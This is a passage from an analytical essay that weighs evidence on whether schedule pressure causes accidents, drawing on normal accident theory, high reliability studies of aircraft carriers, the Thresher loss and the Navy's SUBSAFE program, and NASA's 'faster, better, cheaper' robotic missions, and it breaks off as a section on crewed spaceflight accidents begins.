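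In *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, Ward (2010) defended NASA's cheap robotic missions of the 1990s, several of which failed, by counting successes per dollar. He argued that ten successes for the price of one would be a bargain even if they came with 10,000 failures at no extra cost. He conceded that such a deal would be "quite unattractive" with astronauts aboard, but added that slow programs do not guarantee their safety either. For crewed spacecraft and nuclear weapons, where each failure may be a catastrophe, the failure rate matters much more than successes per dollar.

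Ward also treats fast, inexpensive, simple and tiny as one idea. A small, simple project will usually finish sooner and have fewer ways to fail, so his cases cannot show that speed made the difference. Ward could reply that a short deadline makes a team keep its design simple. That is plausible when the deadline comes first and the team is allowed to cut the work to fit, but less plausible when managers set a short schedule because the job is simple.

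Ward cites the space historian Howard McCurdy's finding that NASA's cheap missions went badly when leaders "reduced cost and schedule faster than they lessened complexity". Similarly, in the simulation by Leveson's group, the project with less to do finished sooner and scored higher on safety. To separate the effect of speed from that of project size, researchers would have to compare teams that had the same task but different amounts of time.

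## The view that organization matters more than pace

Two ideas about accidents would each make pace secondary. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought some technologies would have serious accidents however carefully people ran them. If so, an extra year of preparation would leave the main danger in place. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought some organizations could run hazardous operations at high speed for years with very few accidents. A good enough organization would then not need a slow schedule to be safe.

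### Normal accidents

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal* explains that the theory applies to systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small failures in different places can combine in ways the designers did not expect and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

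A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. When part of it gives way, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take an absent colleague's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

Three Mile Island was complex and tightly coupled. Four things failed, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have melted if a newcomer had not worked out the problem about two hours into the accident.

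Testing cannot rule out such combinations because there are too many. A plant with 100 parts that can fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and about 3.9 million possible sets of four. Adding safety devices creates more combinations. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

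Perrow used "normal" to mean inescapable, and he expected such accidents to be rare. He thought society should abandon, scale back or redesign a technology if such an accident could kill hundreds of people at once.

In the accidents that best fit Perrow's theory, nobody is in a hurry or makes a serious mistake. But he accepted that production pressure causes more of the small failures that can combine to cause an accident. A modest rise in the chance of each failure can make it far more likely that they all happen together, so pace could matter a great deal even in the systems his theory describes.

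Perrow also thought that most accidents were simpler component failures that someone could have prevented. He put *Challenger* and Chernobyl in this group, and named production pressure as one reason people fail to prevent such accidents. According to Space Insider's *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests*, the researcher Leo Tasca applied Perrow's categories to NASA's four major crewed accidents and found that only Apollo 13 was a normal accident. Tasca linked the other three to pressures such as tight schedules and limited budgets. Haste could therefore have caused many of the best-known disasters even if normal accident theory is correct.

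### Carrier flight decks

The Berkeley group began with organizations that seemed likely to fail but had not. Its members included Todd La Porte, a political scientist; Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist; and Karlene Roberts, who studied organizations. Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied air traffic control, a California electricity company and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers, and their work became known as high reliability theory.

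An aircraft carrier launches and lands planes on a short, moving runway crowded with fuel and live weapons. Many of the crew are about twenty years old, and almost all leave within forty months. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) tried to explain why carrier flight operations worked so well under these conditions.

Part of their answer was redundancy, meaning that someone or something else can do a job if the first attempt fails. Cables stop each landing aircraft, and four engines control how hard the cables pull. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. Too strong a pull can tear off the aircraft's hook, and too weak a pull can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. The crew repeats the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a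 mistake.

By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on USS *Enterprise*. These required about a million settings, and there was no recorded loss of an aircraft from a wrong setting. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about three losses per million settings. The Shuttle's 135 flights were far too few to establish such a low rate. Frequent landings gave the Navy strong evidence of safety, but only for one kind of error.

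Decisions on the flight deck also depend less on rank than the researchers had expected. Even the lowest-ranking sailor has a duty to halt flying when they see certain dangers, without first asking a superior. The Navy does not punish sailors for mistaken halts, and officers often praise correct ones in public. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, describes this more generally as deference to expertise. Managers make routine decisions, but in emergencies and very busy periods the people who know most about the problem take over.

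Because people leave so often, training never stops. Rochlin and colleagues thought this helped prevent the complacency that can develop in a stable workforce. Crews also watch closely for small errors. Experienced sailors listen to several channels at once for anything out of the routine, and the Navy's manuals forbid actions that have ended badly before. But the Navy did not document wrong cable settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody could say how often the cross-checks had prevented an accident.

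These ships were vulnerable to schedule pressure despite their high cadence. The researchers followed one carrier whose pre-deployment training the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher". They also thought that a difficult exercise, which combined parts of two usually separate ones, might have contributed to USS *Enterprise* running aground on a rock off San Diego. Although these were impressions rather than measurements, they are some evidence, from the founding study of high reliability theory, that cutting preparation is dangerous even in an excellent organization. The researchers also warned that the Navy was reluctant to admit it was not ready "until the situation is far into the red zone".

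### Criticism of both theories

Perrow accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied to remain objective, as Bourrier (2011) recounts in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*. The team had also chosen organizations it already believed to be reliable, and studying only successes creates the same problem as studying only accidents. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still chooses organizations this way, and that the early studies covered only parts of larger organizations, such as a flight deck without the rest of the Navy.

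The selected organizations may also have faced easier problems than it appeared. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that carriers and air traffic control are loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. A sailor can safely call off a carrier landing because there is usually little other traffic nearby, whereas a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly toward another plane taking off.

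The Berkeley researchers also watched carriers in peacetime, when captains could postpone flying in bad weather with few consequences. The technology was stable and the crews understood it well. People developing a new spacecraft or weapon often don't know how it will fail, so the sailors' success with familiar equipment is weak evidence about development programs.

It is also unclear how reliable the organizations were. Dulac and colleagues write that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. They also criticize an early definition by Roberts, which counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. An organization that carries out 1,000 hazardous operations a day and has one catastrophe in every 50,000 operations could pass a test like this and still have a catastrophe about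 every seven weeks.

Perrow's theory has a different weakness. The Berkeley group pointed to organizations that had far fewer accidents than the theory seemed to predict, and Leveson and colleagues extended this objection to whole industries. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He rated mining lower on both properties, but it has always been dangerous. Perrow himself acknowledged that he might have classified some systems partly by how often he thought they had accidents. If he did, the match between his categories and the accident record is partly circular. Hopkins adds in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents and leaves its main terms unclear.

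Leveson and colleagues also reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They agree with Perrow that backup devices add complexity, but they think engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate parts that might interfere with each other. Such changes often take time, so a longer schedule might help after all if engineers use it to simplify the machine.

La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought they were, and when he tested both against the record of US nuclear weapons, he found more support for Perrow's. The theories may apply to different problems. Perrow's is mainly about what can go wrong in a given design, while the Berkeley studies describe how people can catch mistakes when a design gives them time to act.

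### Rickover and the *Nautilus*

The US Navy's nuclear submarines are a better test of the organizational view, because the Navy had to develop new technology as well as operate it. Nobody had built a reactor that could drive a ship before. Congress authorized USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, in 1951, and it first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, about three and a half years later and about six years after the main reactor contract in late 1948.

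Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for reactors. This gave him unusual control over specifications, money and contractors. His engineers checked the contractors' work in detail. To save time, the program used concurrency, starting production before development and testing had finished. Contractors built a full-size prototype of the reactor plant in the Idaho desert while a shipyard was building *Nautilus*. In 1953 Rickover ran the prototype for about four days, long enough for a submarine to cross the Atlantic, and overruled engineers who feared it would be damaged. A failure there would have been expensive but would not have stranded a crew under the sea.

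Rickover was also willing to lose time. A steam pipe burst on *Nautilus* during dockside tests in September 1954, and investigators found that the shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe. Nobody could be sure how much of it was aboard, so Rickover ordered workers to tear out and replace all the suspect piping.

*Nautilus* shows that a program can move quickly and still stop for a serious fault. But it is one program, and it is famous because it succeeded. The sodium-cooled reactor in the Navy's second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, gave so much trouble that the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled one. Size may also help explain why naval reactors have been safe. Perrow thought they were safer than civilian ones partly because they were smaller and did not have to produce huge amounts of power continuously.

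### The loss of the *Thresher*

Rickover had authority over a submarine's reactor, while other Navy offices were responsible for most of the rest. On April 10, 1963, USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. It was the first submarine of a new class. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), a history by the command that oversees Navy shipbuilding, describes it as the fastest and quietest submarine of its time.

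The Navy never established exactly why *Thresher* sank. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. One or more probably failed, and water flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the pipes.

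This looks like one of Perrow's accidents, because a leak disabled the propulsion just when the crew needed it to reach the surface. But some of the faults were preventable. During *Thresher*'s last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of the joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, on what the Navy called a "not-to-delay vessel basis". They found that 14 percent were substandard. Sullivan extrapolated this to more than 400 bad joints across the submarine. If the tested joints were typical, the 95 percent confidence interval for that total runs from about 270 to 610.

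People who blame haste can also cite *Thresher*, because the Navy had a test that could find bad joints but limited the testing to avoid delay. A defender of the organizational view would reply that the deeper fault was that no one had both the duty and the power to keep the submarine in port until inspectors had checked the remaining joints.

### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. The program is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and reactors.

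SUBSAFE divides certification into design, materials, fabrication and testing. In each area the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed record of a weld or the result of a pressure test. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however good it is. NAVSEA says the records trace some materials back to the mine. Under such a rule, an inspector could not assume an untested joint was good just because nobody had found a fault in it.

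Auditors check the records and a sample of the installed equipment before a new or overhauled submarine begins sea trials. After the trials, officials review the evidence again before allowing the submarine to operate without restrictions. Later repairs to any part that SUBSAFE covers need new signatures, and crews and shipyards must inspect critical equipment at set intervals.

In the system Sullivan described in 2003, three offices share control. Technical authorities set the standards and decide whether to allow exceptions. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and must also comply with the standards. A separate safety office audits everyone's work. The program manager presents the evidence for certification with the other two offices present, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. Under the Pentagon's 2025 strategy, by contrast,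 the engineers who certify designs would be accountable to program leaders.

The separation was incomplete. The safety office and the submarine engineers both belonged to the Navy's undersea warfare directorate, whose head certified submarines after major overhauls. They did not answer to the program manager, but they shared a superior who had an interest in returning submarines to sea. A different directorate, led by Sullivan, had final authority over technical requirements.

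The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later recommended SUBSAFE as a model for NASA, where it wanted an independent technical authority.

### Submarine losses before and after

The Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about twenty between 1963 and 2023, when NAVSEA repeated these figures.

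*Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy had shortened its 1967 overhaul to keep it available and postponed the work needed for certification. Its loss does not clearly show what happens without SUBSAFE, because Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes the program would not have prevented. NAVSEA later said that *Scorpion* sank "for unknown reasons". If the reasons are unknown, nobody can be confident about whether certification would have saved it.

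The old rate is also a poor guide to what would have happened after 1963. Thirteen of the sixteen losses came before 1945, and four of those occurred while the United States was fighting the Second World War. The Navy lost only three submarines in the next eighteen years, so the rate had already fallen to about one every six years before SUBSAFE existed. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more by 2023, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 2,000. Luck alone therefore probably does not explain the improvement since 1963, although many things besides SUBSAFE changed.

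The case for SUBSAFE itself is much weaker if one counts only the accidents it was designed to prevent. Of the three postwar losses, *Cochino* sank in 1949 after battery explosions and *Stickleback* in 1958 after a collision. *Thresher* is the only one that probably sank because of a leaking pipe. Leaving out *Scorpion*, there was one such loss in 78 years. If the risk had been constant, there would have been about a 23 percent chance of that loss falling in the first 18 years. The before-and-after comparison also favors SUBSAFE because the Navy created it in response to a loss, so the period before it was bound to end with one.

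Better technology could explain part of the improvement. Nuclear submarines don't depend on large batteries for propulsion underwater, and designers have improved hulls, sonar and navigation since the 1960s. But the Soviet and Russian navies still lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 2000. The Soviet comparison suggests that something about American design, construction or operation mattered. It cannot isolate the effect of SUBSAFE, because the two countries also differed in money, industry and how fast they built submarines.

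The smaller fleet probably explains less of the drop in losses. The US had more than 100 submarines for most of the Cold War and has had about 70 in recent years. At the postwar loss rate, even a fleet half its earlier size for the whole sixty years would have lost about five submarines, and the chance of losing one or none would have been only about 4 percent.

Money is harder to rule out. Dulac and colleagues point out that in peacetime the Navy can keep a nuclear submarine that does not meet safety goals in port for a long time, whereas NASA often faces outside pressure to carry on. But the Navy's funding was limited, and Sullivan warned in 2003 that staff cuts threatened the Navy's ability to supervise submarine construction and maintenance.

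The count of lost submarines also doesn't show changes in how well SUBSAFE works. In the mid-1980s a review found complacency and a tendency to treat strict requirements as goals. The Navy lost no submarines during that lax period or after it tightened the program again. Either SUBSAFE had enough margin to tolerate some neglect, or the Navy was lucky.

The count omits some fatal accidents. In 2001 the nuclear submarine USS *Greeneville*, which was running behind schedule, surfaced under a Japanese training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, and killed nine people. Writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003), Roberts said that members of the crew did not question their captain, although their jobs required it, and that a culture of reliability had broken down within hours. The accident is not in the count because the submarine survived and SUBSAFE does not cover this kind of mistake.

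### Stopping work and saving time

SUBSAFE does not show that a good organization makes schedule pressure harmless, because the program works partly by letting people delay a submarine. If an office finds that a weld record is missing and holds up sea trials for a month, the extra safety comes from both the rule and the delay. Sullivan gave no figures for how much time certification adds. Certification may save time overall if workers find bad joints before they close up the hull, or it may lengthen every overhaul.

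Rickover's program and SUBSAFE also differ in who can stop work. Rickover controlled both the technical standards and the pace of reactor development, so he alone could decide to replace the piping on *Nautilus*. SUBSAFE divides that power among three offices because a manager responsible for the schedule might not make the same choice. Rickover's arrangement can be faster, but it depends heavily on one person's judgment. If another program gave one person the same authority and that person was unwilling to replace bad pipe, nobody else would be in a position to insist on it.

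## Robotic spacecraft: did shorter schedules raise the failure rate?

From 1992, NASA's policy was to build robotic spacecraft faster and more cheaply than before. It retreated from this policy around 2000, after losing several of them. Because NASA built fast and slow missions within a few years of each other, often with the same laboratories and contractors, comparing them is the closest thing to an experiment on pace that spaceflight offers. However, NASA did not assign missions to fast and slow schedules at random.

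### What NASA changed

Daniel Goldin, who became NASA's administrator in 1992, wanted many small missions, so that losing one would matter less. He called the policy "faster, better, cheaper". *Evaluating Small Satellites* (Mosher, Bitten and colleagues, 1999) compared 18 missions begun under the policy with 10 begun before it. Average development time fell from 7.1 years to 3.6, and average cost from $654 million to $96 million. The spacecraft also shrank, from about 3,000 kilograms to 400, so NASA was attempting much less on each mission as well as working faster.

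Staff had to cover more projects. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages many of NASA's planetary missions, had usually run one to four flight projects in a year. Within three years it was running 10 to 15, according to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000). Experienced managers were retiring, and newcomers took over many of the projects.

Some reviews became less independent. On Mars Polar Lander, the project's own flight system manager chaired all the subsystem reviews. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) notes that the lab normally gave that job to outside experts.

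Goldin also told staff that it was OK to fail. Tony Spear, who had managed the policy's most famous success, Mars Pathfinder, wrote in *NASA FBC Task Final Report* that Goldin meant honorable failures on difficult missions, not careless mistakes. Spear still supported the approach, but he thought the failure rate was too high, and blamed most failures on poor communication and on mistakes in engineering and management. He also thought NASA had set the cost limits for some later missions too low.

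### How many missions failed

The usual count is 16 missions and 6 failures, or 38 percent. The six appear to be the satellites Lewis, Clark and WIRE, the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Mars Polar Lander, and Deep Space 2, a pair of small Mars probes. A mission counts as a failure if it never did its main job, which includes Clark, cancelled by NASA before launch, but not spacecraft that arrived late or damaged. Because there were so few missions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 15 to 65 percent.

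Mosher's group finished its study shortly before the Mars losses. It counted five catastrophic failures in 18 missions, including Clark and HETE, a satellite that never separated from its rocket. It also counted three partial failures. One was Mars Global Surveyor, which had a damaged solar panel, though NASA's assessment team later called it "an extraordinary success".

The failure rate depends even more on the period than on the definition. According to strategy+business' *The rocket science of low-cost innovation*, McCurdy, the historian whom Ward cites, studied 31 low-cost NASA missions from 1992 to 2008. The first seven succeeded, eight of the next 14 failed, and the last ten succeeded. If the eight failures had been randomly distributed among the 31 missions, the chance of all eight landing in the middle group would be about 1 in 2,600. McCurdy presumably knew the outcomes when he chose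 the groups, which makes the pattern less surprising than those odds suggest, but something probably went wrong in the middle years.

Bitten, Shinn and Mahr found a similar pattern in *Assessing the Benefits of NASA Category 3, Low Cost Class C/D Missions*. They sorted 62 NASA missions from 1997 to 2011 into three categories, mainly by cost and priority. Six of the 23 missions in the cheapest category failed, all between 1997 and 2002.

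| Count | Missions | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual count | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Usual count without Clark | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Mosher and colleagues, catastrophic failures | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| The same, with partial failures | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| The same, catastrophic only, without Clark and HETE | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| McCurdy, all low-cost missions | 31 | 8 | 26% |
| McCurdy, middle group only | 14 | 8 | 57% |
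| Bitten and colleagues, cheapest category | 23 | 6 | 26% |

In Mosher's comparison, one of the ten older missions was a total loss, compared with 28 percent of the newer ones. If the old and new missions had been equally risky, a gap at least that large would still have occurred by chance more than a quarter of the time. Adding the two 1999 Mars spacecraft lowers that chance to about 15 percent. The policy may well have raised the failure rate, but the counts alone are weak evidence that it did.

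### One large mission or several small ones

As Ward argued, a higher failure rate could still be a good bargain. Mosher's group measured scientific output in instrument-months, the number of instruments multiplied by the months they worked, so a lost mission counts as zero. Including failures, the older missions averaged 305 instrument-months and the cheap ones averaged 79.

For the $654 million that an average older mission cost, NASA could buy about 6.8 cheap ones:

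6.8 × 79 ≈ 540 instrument-months, compared with 305

The cheap missions therefore returned about 75 percent more per dollar. Mosher and colleagues report the advantage as 57 percent in one place and 74 percent in another, and their averages fit the higher figure.

Buying several missions also spreads the risk. If NASA buys six, each with an independent 28 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing all six is about 1 in 2,200, compared with 1 in 10 for a single expensive mission. But the chance of losing at least one is 86 percent, so an agency that chooses several cheaper missions as the better bargain has to expect regular public failures.

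The two Mars spacecraft cost $329 million together and returned no science from Mars. Including them cuts the cheap missions' output from 0.82 to roughly 0.69 instrument-months per million dollars, still more than the older missions achieved. If the surviving spacecraft did as well as before, the cheap missions would lose their advantage only at a failure rate of about 54 to 59 percent. NASA lost 57 percent of the missions in McCurdy's middle group, the group with the worst losses, so the cheap missions may have had no advantage there.

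Instrument-months per dollar is a crude measure because it counts a simple magnetometer the same as an imaging radar. Bitten and colleagues found that the cheapest category delivered the most instrument-months per dollar, but only about as much data per dollar as the others. Some science also needs a large spacecraft, and NASA could not have replaced the Hubble telescope with seven small ones.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

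The investigations of the 1999 losses are the best evidence of how haste and tight budgets affected work inside a project. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the first loss to a unit error. The orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed, and it regularly fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing slightly changed its course. Ground software reported the impulse from these firings in pound-seconds, but JPL's navigators expected newton-seconds, so they underestimated each firing's effect by a factor of 4.45.

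The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar panel. Engineers had planned to cancel the effect by flipping the spacecraft every day, but they later dropped the plan without telling the navigators. Over nine months the errors added up. The orbiter came within about 57 kilometers of Mars instead of the intended 226, and engineers thought it could not survive below 80.

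The project missed several chances to catch the mistake. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. Faulty files kept the navigators from using the thruster data until April 1999. Within a week of starting to use it, they could see something was wrong, but they discussed it by email instead of using the formal system for reporting problems. Shortly before arrival, staff talked about a final course correction that might have raised the orbiter to a safer height, but nobody had prepared the procedure.

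Money probably mattered more than time here. The navigation team was running three missions at once, and only the team leader and one navigator worked on the orbiter. They had about five months between the first signs of trouble and the arrival at Mars. A longer development schedule might have allowed a proper software test, but once the orbiter was in flight, the team mainly lacked staff and clear responsibility for resolving the discrepancy.

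### Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2

Polar Lander reached Mars ten weeks later, in December 1999, and was never heard from again. The project had saved money by leaving out equipment that would have sent data during the descent, so the cause is uncertain. JPL's investigators thought the engines had probably shut down too early. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown but could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the ground. The software would have kept that signal in memory. At a height of about 40 meters, it would have started checking for touchdown, read the stored signal and switched off the engines.

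Engineers had run a test that could have revealed this fault, but a design error had left the sensors wrongly wired, and they did not repeat the test with the correct wiring. After the orbiter's loss, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the lander could fail. The experts identified this fault as a possibility, but the contractor Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing reassured them, so the review did not make up for the failure to repeat the test.

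The project was short of money and time. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many important technical areas had only one person each, with no colleague to check the work. The orbiter and lander together cost about $190 million to develop, slightly less than Pathfinder alone, although they carried about three times as much science. NASA's assessment team judged the pair underfunded by at least 30 percent.

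The team also explained that the project could not adjust because its launch date, rocket, scientific payload and budget were all more or less fixed, so any trouble reduced margins or increased risk. Chances to launch to Mars come about every 26 months and last about one month, so a project that needed ten more weeks would have had to wait more than two years.

Deep Space 2, which traveled with the lander, is the clearest case of a project dropping a test because of its schedule. Its two probes were supposed to hit the ground at about 200 meters per second and keep working. The project had planned an impact test of a complete probe with its power on, but dropped it partly because of the schedule and partly because the engineers wanted the hardware for other tests. Senior managers agreed. Both probes were lost. The investigators never found a probable cause, so nobody knows whether the test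 would have saved them.

### Bearden's complexity index

David Bearden, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government, compared failed missions with successful ones. In a paper presented in May 2000, he asked when a mission was "too fast and too cheap". He studied more than 40 American missions launched in the 1990s, in four steps:

1. For each of 21 characteristics, such as mass, power and data rate, Bearden ranked the missions and turned each rank into a score between 0 and 1.
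2. He averaged each mission's scores to get its complexity index.
3. He plotted development time against the index and fitted a curve, then did the same for the cost of the spacecraft.
4. He marked the failed and impaired missions and looked at where they fell.

Bitten (2008), in *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends*, applies a later version of the index to an example spacecraft. Its 1,750 watts of power put it at the 89th percentile, while its planned life of seven months put it at the 5th. Its average over all the characteristics was 60 percent.

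Bearden's original curve for development time, where C is the complexity index, was approximately:

months = 20.4 × e^(1.24C)

A mission of middling complexity (C = 0.5) would typically take 38 months, and one with C = 0.9 would take about 62. Cost rises much more steeply over the same range, from about $16 million to $76 million.

The failures were mostly among the most complex missions. Bitten reproduces a summary of the results in which NASA's failed and impaired missions had an average complexity of 93 percent, compared with 58 percent for the successes. Bitten also describes a "no-fly zone" of missions with too little time or money for their complexity. If the zone is real, a three-year schedule may be safe for a simple satellite but too risky for a Mars lander.

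But Bearden could show that haste was the problem, rather than complexity itself, only if the failed missions had less time than successful missions of similar complexity.

### The reply from Goddard

Analysts working with NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center doubted that shorter schedules had raised the failure rate. Goddard ran a series of small, cheap science satellites, and its experience did not match Bearden's conclusions. It also had an interest in defending this approach. In *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, Smart, Fryer and Born tried to reproduce Bearden's study. They had no data for two of the missions, and they used 14 characteristics instead of 21 because some of Bearden's overlapped. For example, counting a spacecraft's power at both the start and end of its life gives power extra weight.

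These changes lowered R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, from 0.80 to 0.66 for cost, which is still a strong relationship. For development time, R² fell from 0.46 to 0.07, which is almost no relationship. Only half of the failed missions had less money or time than average for their complexity, about what one would expect if neither mattered.

Smart and colleagues also found that Bearden's index largely tracked spacecraft mass. About half the missions in his data were not NASA's, and some were tiny satellites designed to last only hours or days. When the Goddard group removed the non-NASA missions from an approximate copy of his data, R² for cost fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

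Their working data allow a further check. For nine missions classed as planetary in those data, the table compares the actual development time with the time on Bearden's original curve.

| Mission | Actual months | Months on curve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | 18 | 71 | Worked, with a damaged panel |
| Clementine | 18 | 62 | Mapped the Moon, missed its asteroid |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 30 | 62 | Lost |
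| Deep Space 1 | 33 | 62 | Worked |
| Mars Polar Lander | 30 | 53 | Lost |
| NEAR | 36 | 62 | Reached its asteroid a year late |
| Lunar Prospector | 30 | 47 | Worked |
| Mars Pathfinder | 36 | 51 | Worked |
| ACE | 45 | 52 | Worked |

All nine missions took less time than expected from the curve, but NASA lost only two of them, and those two were not the most rushed. Mars Global Surveyor took a quarter of the expected time and worked well, helped by instruments that NASA had already developed for an earlier mission. The three missions that came closest to the expected time all worked, which may indicate a weak pattern, but nine missions are too few to establish one.

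The cost curve is an even worse guide to the Mars losses. It predicts a cost of about $46 million for a spacecraft as complex as Polar Lander, whose cost in the data is $78 million. By that standard the lander was generously funded, although it had far less money than Pathfinder. The curve is based largely on small satellites in Earth orbit, so it is probably of little use for judging what a Mars landing requires.

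TRACE and WIRE, two small telescopes that Goddard built itself, are a closer match. Both had a complexity score of 0.55 and took 24 months, and they cost $21 million and $22 million. TRACE worked, but WIRE lost its frozen hydrogen coolant within two days because a power surge from its electronics at startup blew off the telescope's cover too soon. Mosher's group thought more testing might have caught the fault. But TRACE was built just as quickly and cheaply, so schedule and budget alone can't explain why only WIRE failed.

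Later work at the Aerospace Corporation gives Bearden some support. Bitten presents an updated version of Bearden's curve for development time, with an R² of 0.72. It covers a much wider range of spacecraft, including very large ones, which tends to raise R². Complex missions seem to take longer in general, but among small missions the index is too imprecise for a manager to judge from it whether 30 months is too short.

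### Separating time from money

The policy cut budgets and schedules together, so it is impossible to tell from the overall failure rate which cut caused the failures. A few missions got more money or more time, but not both. The Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, had only 33 months of development, which Aerospace Corporation analysts judged inadequate. NASA could not move the launch window, so it increased spending from $299 million to $420 million. The project ran double and triple shifts and built extra hardware for testing. Both rovers landed safely in 2004 and worked for years.

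NASA's assessment team found that Deep Space 1, a spacecraft that tested new technology, had also started with inadequate margins. Because it did not depend on a fixed planetary launch date, NASA was able to postpone the launch by several months and reduce what the spacecraft had to do. NASA did not postpone Polar Lander's launch or substantially increase its budget.

McCurdy's last group of missions also suggests that funding affected the failure rate. NASA gave these missions two to three times as much money, relative to their complexity, as the earlier ones, and all ten succeeded. McCurdy also blamed weak management for the middle group's failures. One NASA center had designed, built and operated the spacecraft for most of the early missions, while the work on the failed missions in the middle group was divided among contractors. More money and better organization could each account for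 part of the recovery.

The strongest evidence that schedules mattered comes from missions whose launch dates could not slip. Bitten compared ten planetary missions with 56 in Earth orbit. The planetary missions exceeded their planned development time by an average of only 4 percent, compared with 38 percent for the others, but 70 percent of them failed or were impaired, compared with 16 percent in Earth orbit. A gap in failure rates that large would arise by chance only about once in 900 tries. Some of it must reflect the difficulty of reaching other planets. But a team that finds a fault late can usually take a few more months to fix it if the spacecraft is going into Earth orbit, which a Mars launch window usually doesn't allow.

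These cases suggest that a project is at risk when it has more work than its time and money allow, especially if nobody can reduce the work or move the date. They give little reason to think that a three-year schedule is dangerous in itself. Small budgets look somewhat more harmful than short schedules, because the rover project recovered with extra money but no extra time. Half a dozen well-studied missions are too few to measure the difference.

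Adding reviews may not reduce failures. Bitten and colleagues looked at 14 Air Force missions similar in size to NASA's cheapest ones. The Air Force held fewer formal reviews and concentrated on the riskiest parts of each spacecraft. Two of its missions failed, a rate of 14 percent, compared with 26 percent for NASA. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, and the Air Force missions were mostly short technology demonstrations. The comparison therefore does not show that fewer reviews are safer, but it also provides no evidence that NASA's extra reviews helped. The team behind AIM, a small NASA satellite, proposed ten major reviews but held more than fifty before the design was final. Its project manager thought small, informal reviews by a few experts were among the most useful.

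NASA has since returned to cheap missions and now pays companies fixed prices to carry instruments to the Moon. The first four landers flew in 2024 and 2025. Astrobotic's Peregrine leaked propellant and never attempted a landing, both of Intuitive Machines' landers ended up on their sides, and Firefly's Blue Ghost worked as planned. Peregrine launched about two and a half years late, so its small budget did not bring a short schedule, and the extra time did not prevent the leak.

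## Crewed spaceflight: was schedule pressure a cause of the fatal accidents?

NASA's robotic missions did worst when their launch dates could not move. Most crewed missions could have waited, because politicians and managers, rather than the positions of the planets, set their deadlines. Four accidents between 1967 and 2003 killed eighteen astronauts and cosmonauts, and investigators or historians have blamed each one at least partly on schedule pressure.

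| Accident | What failed | Warning | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
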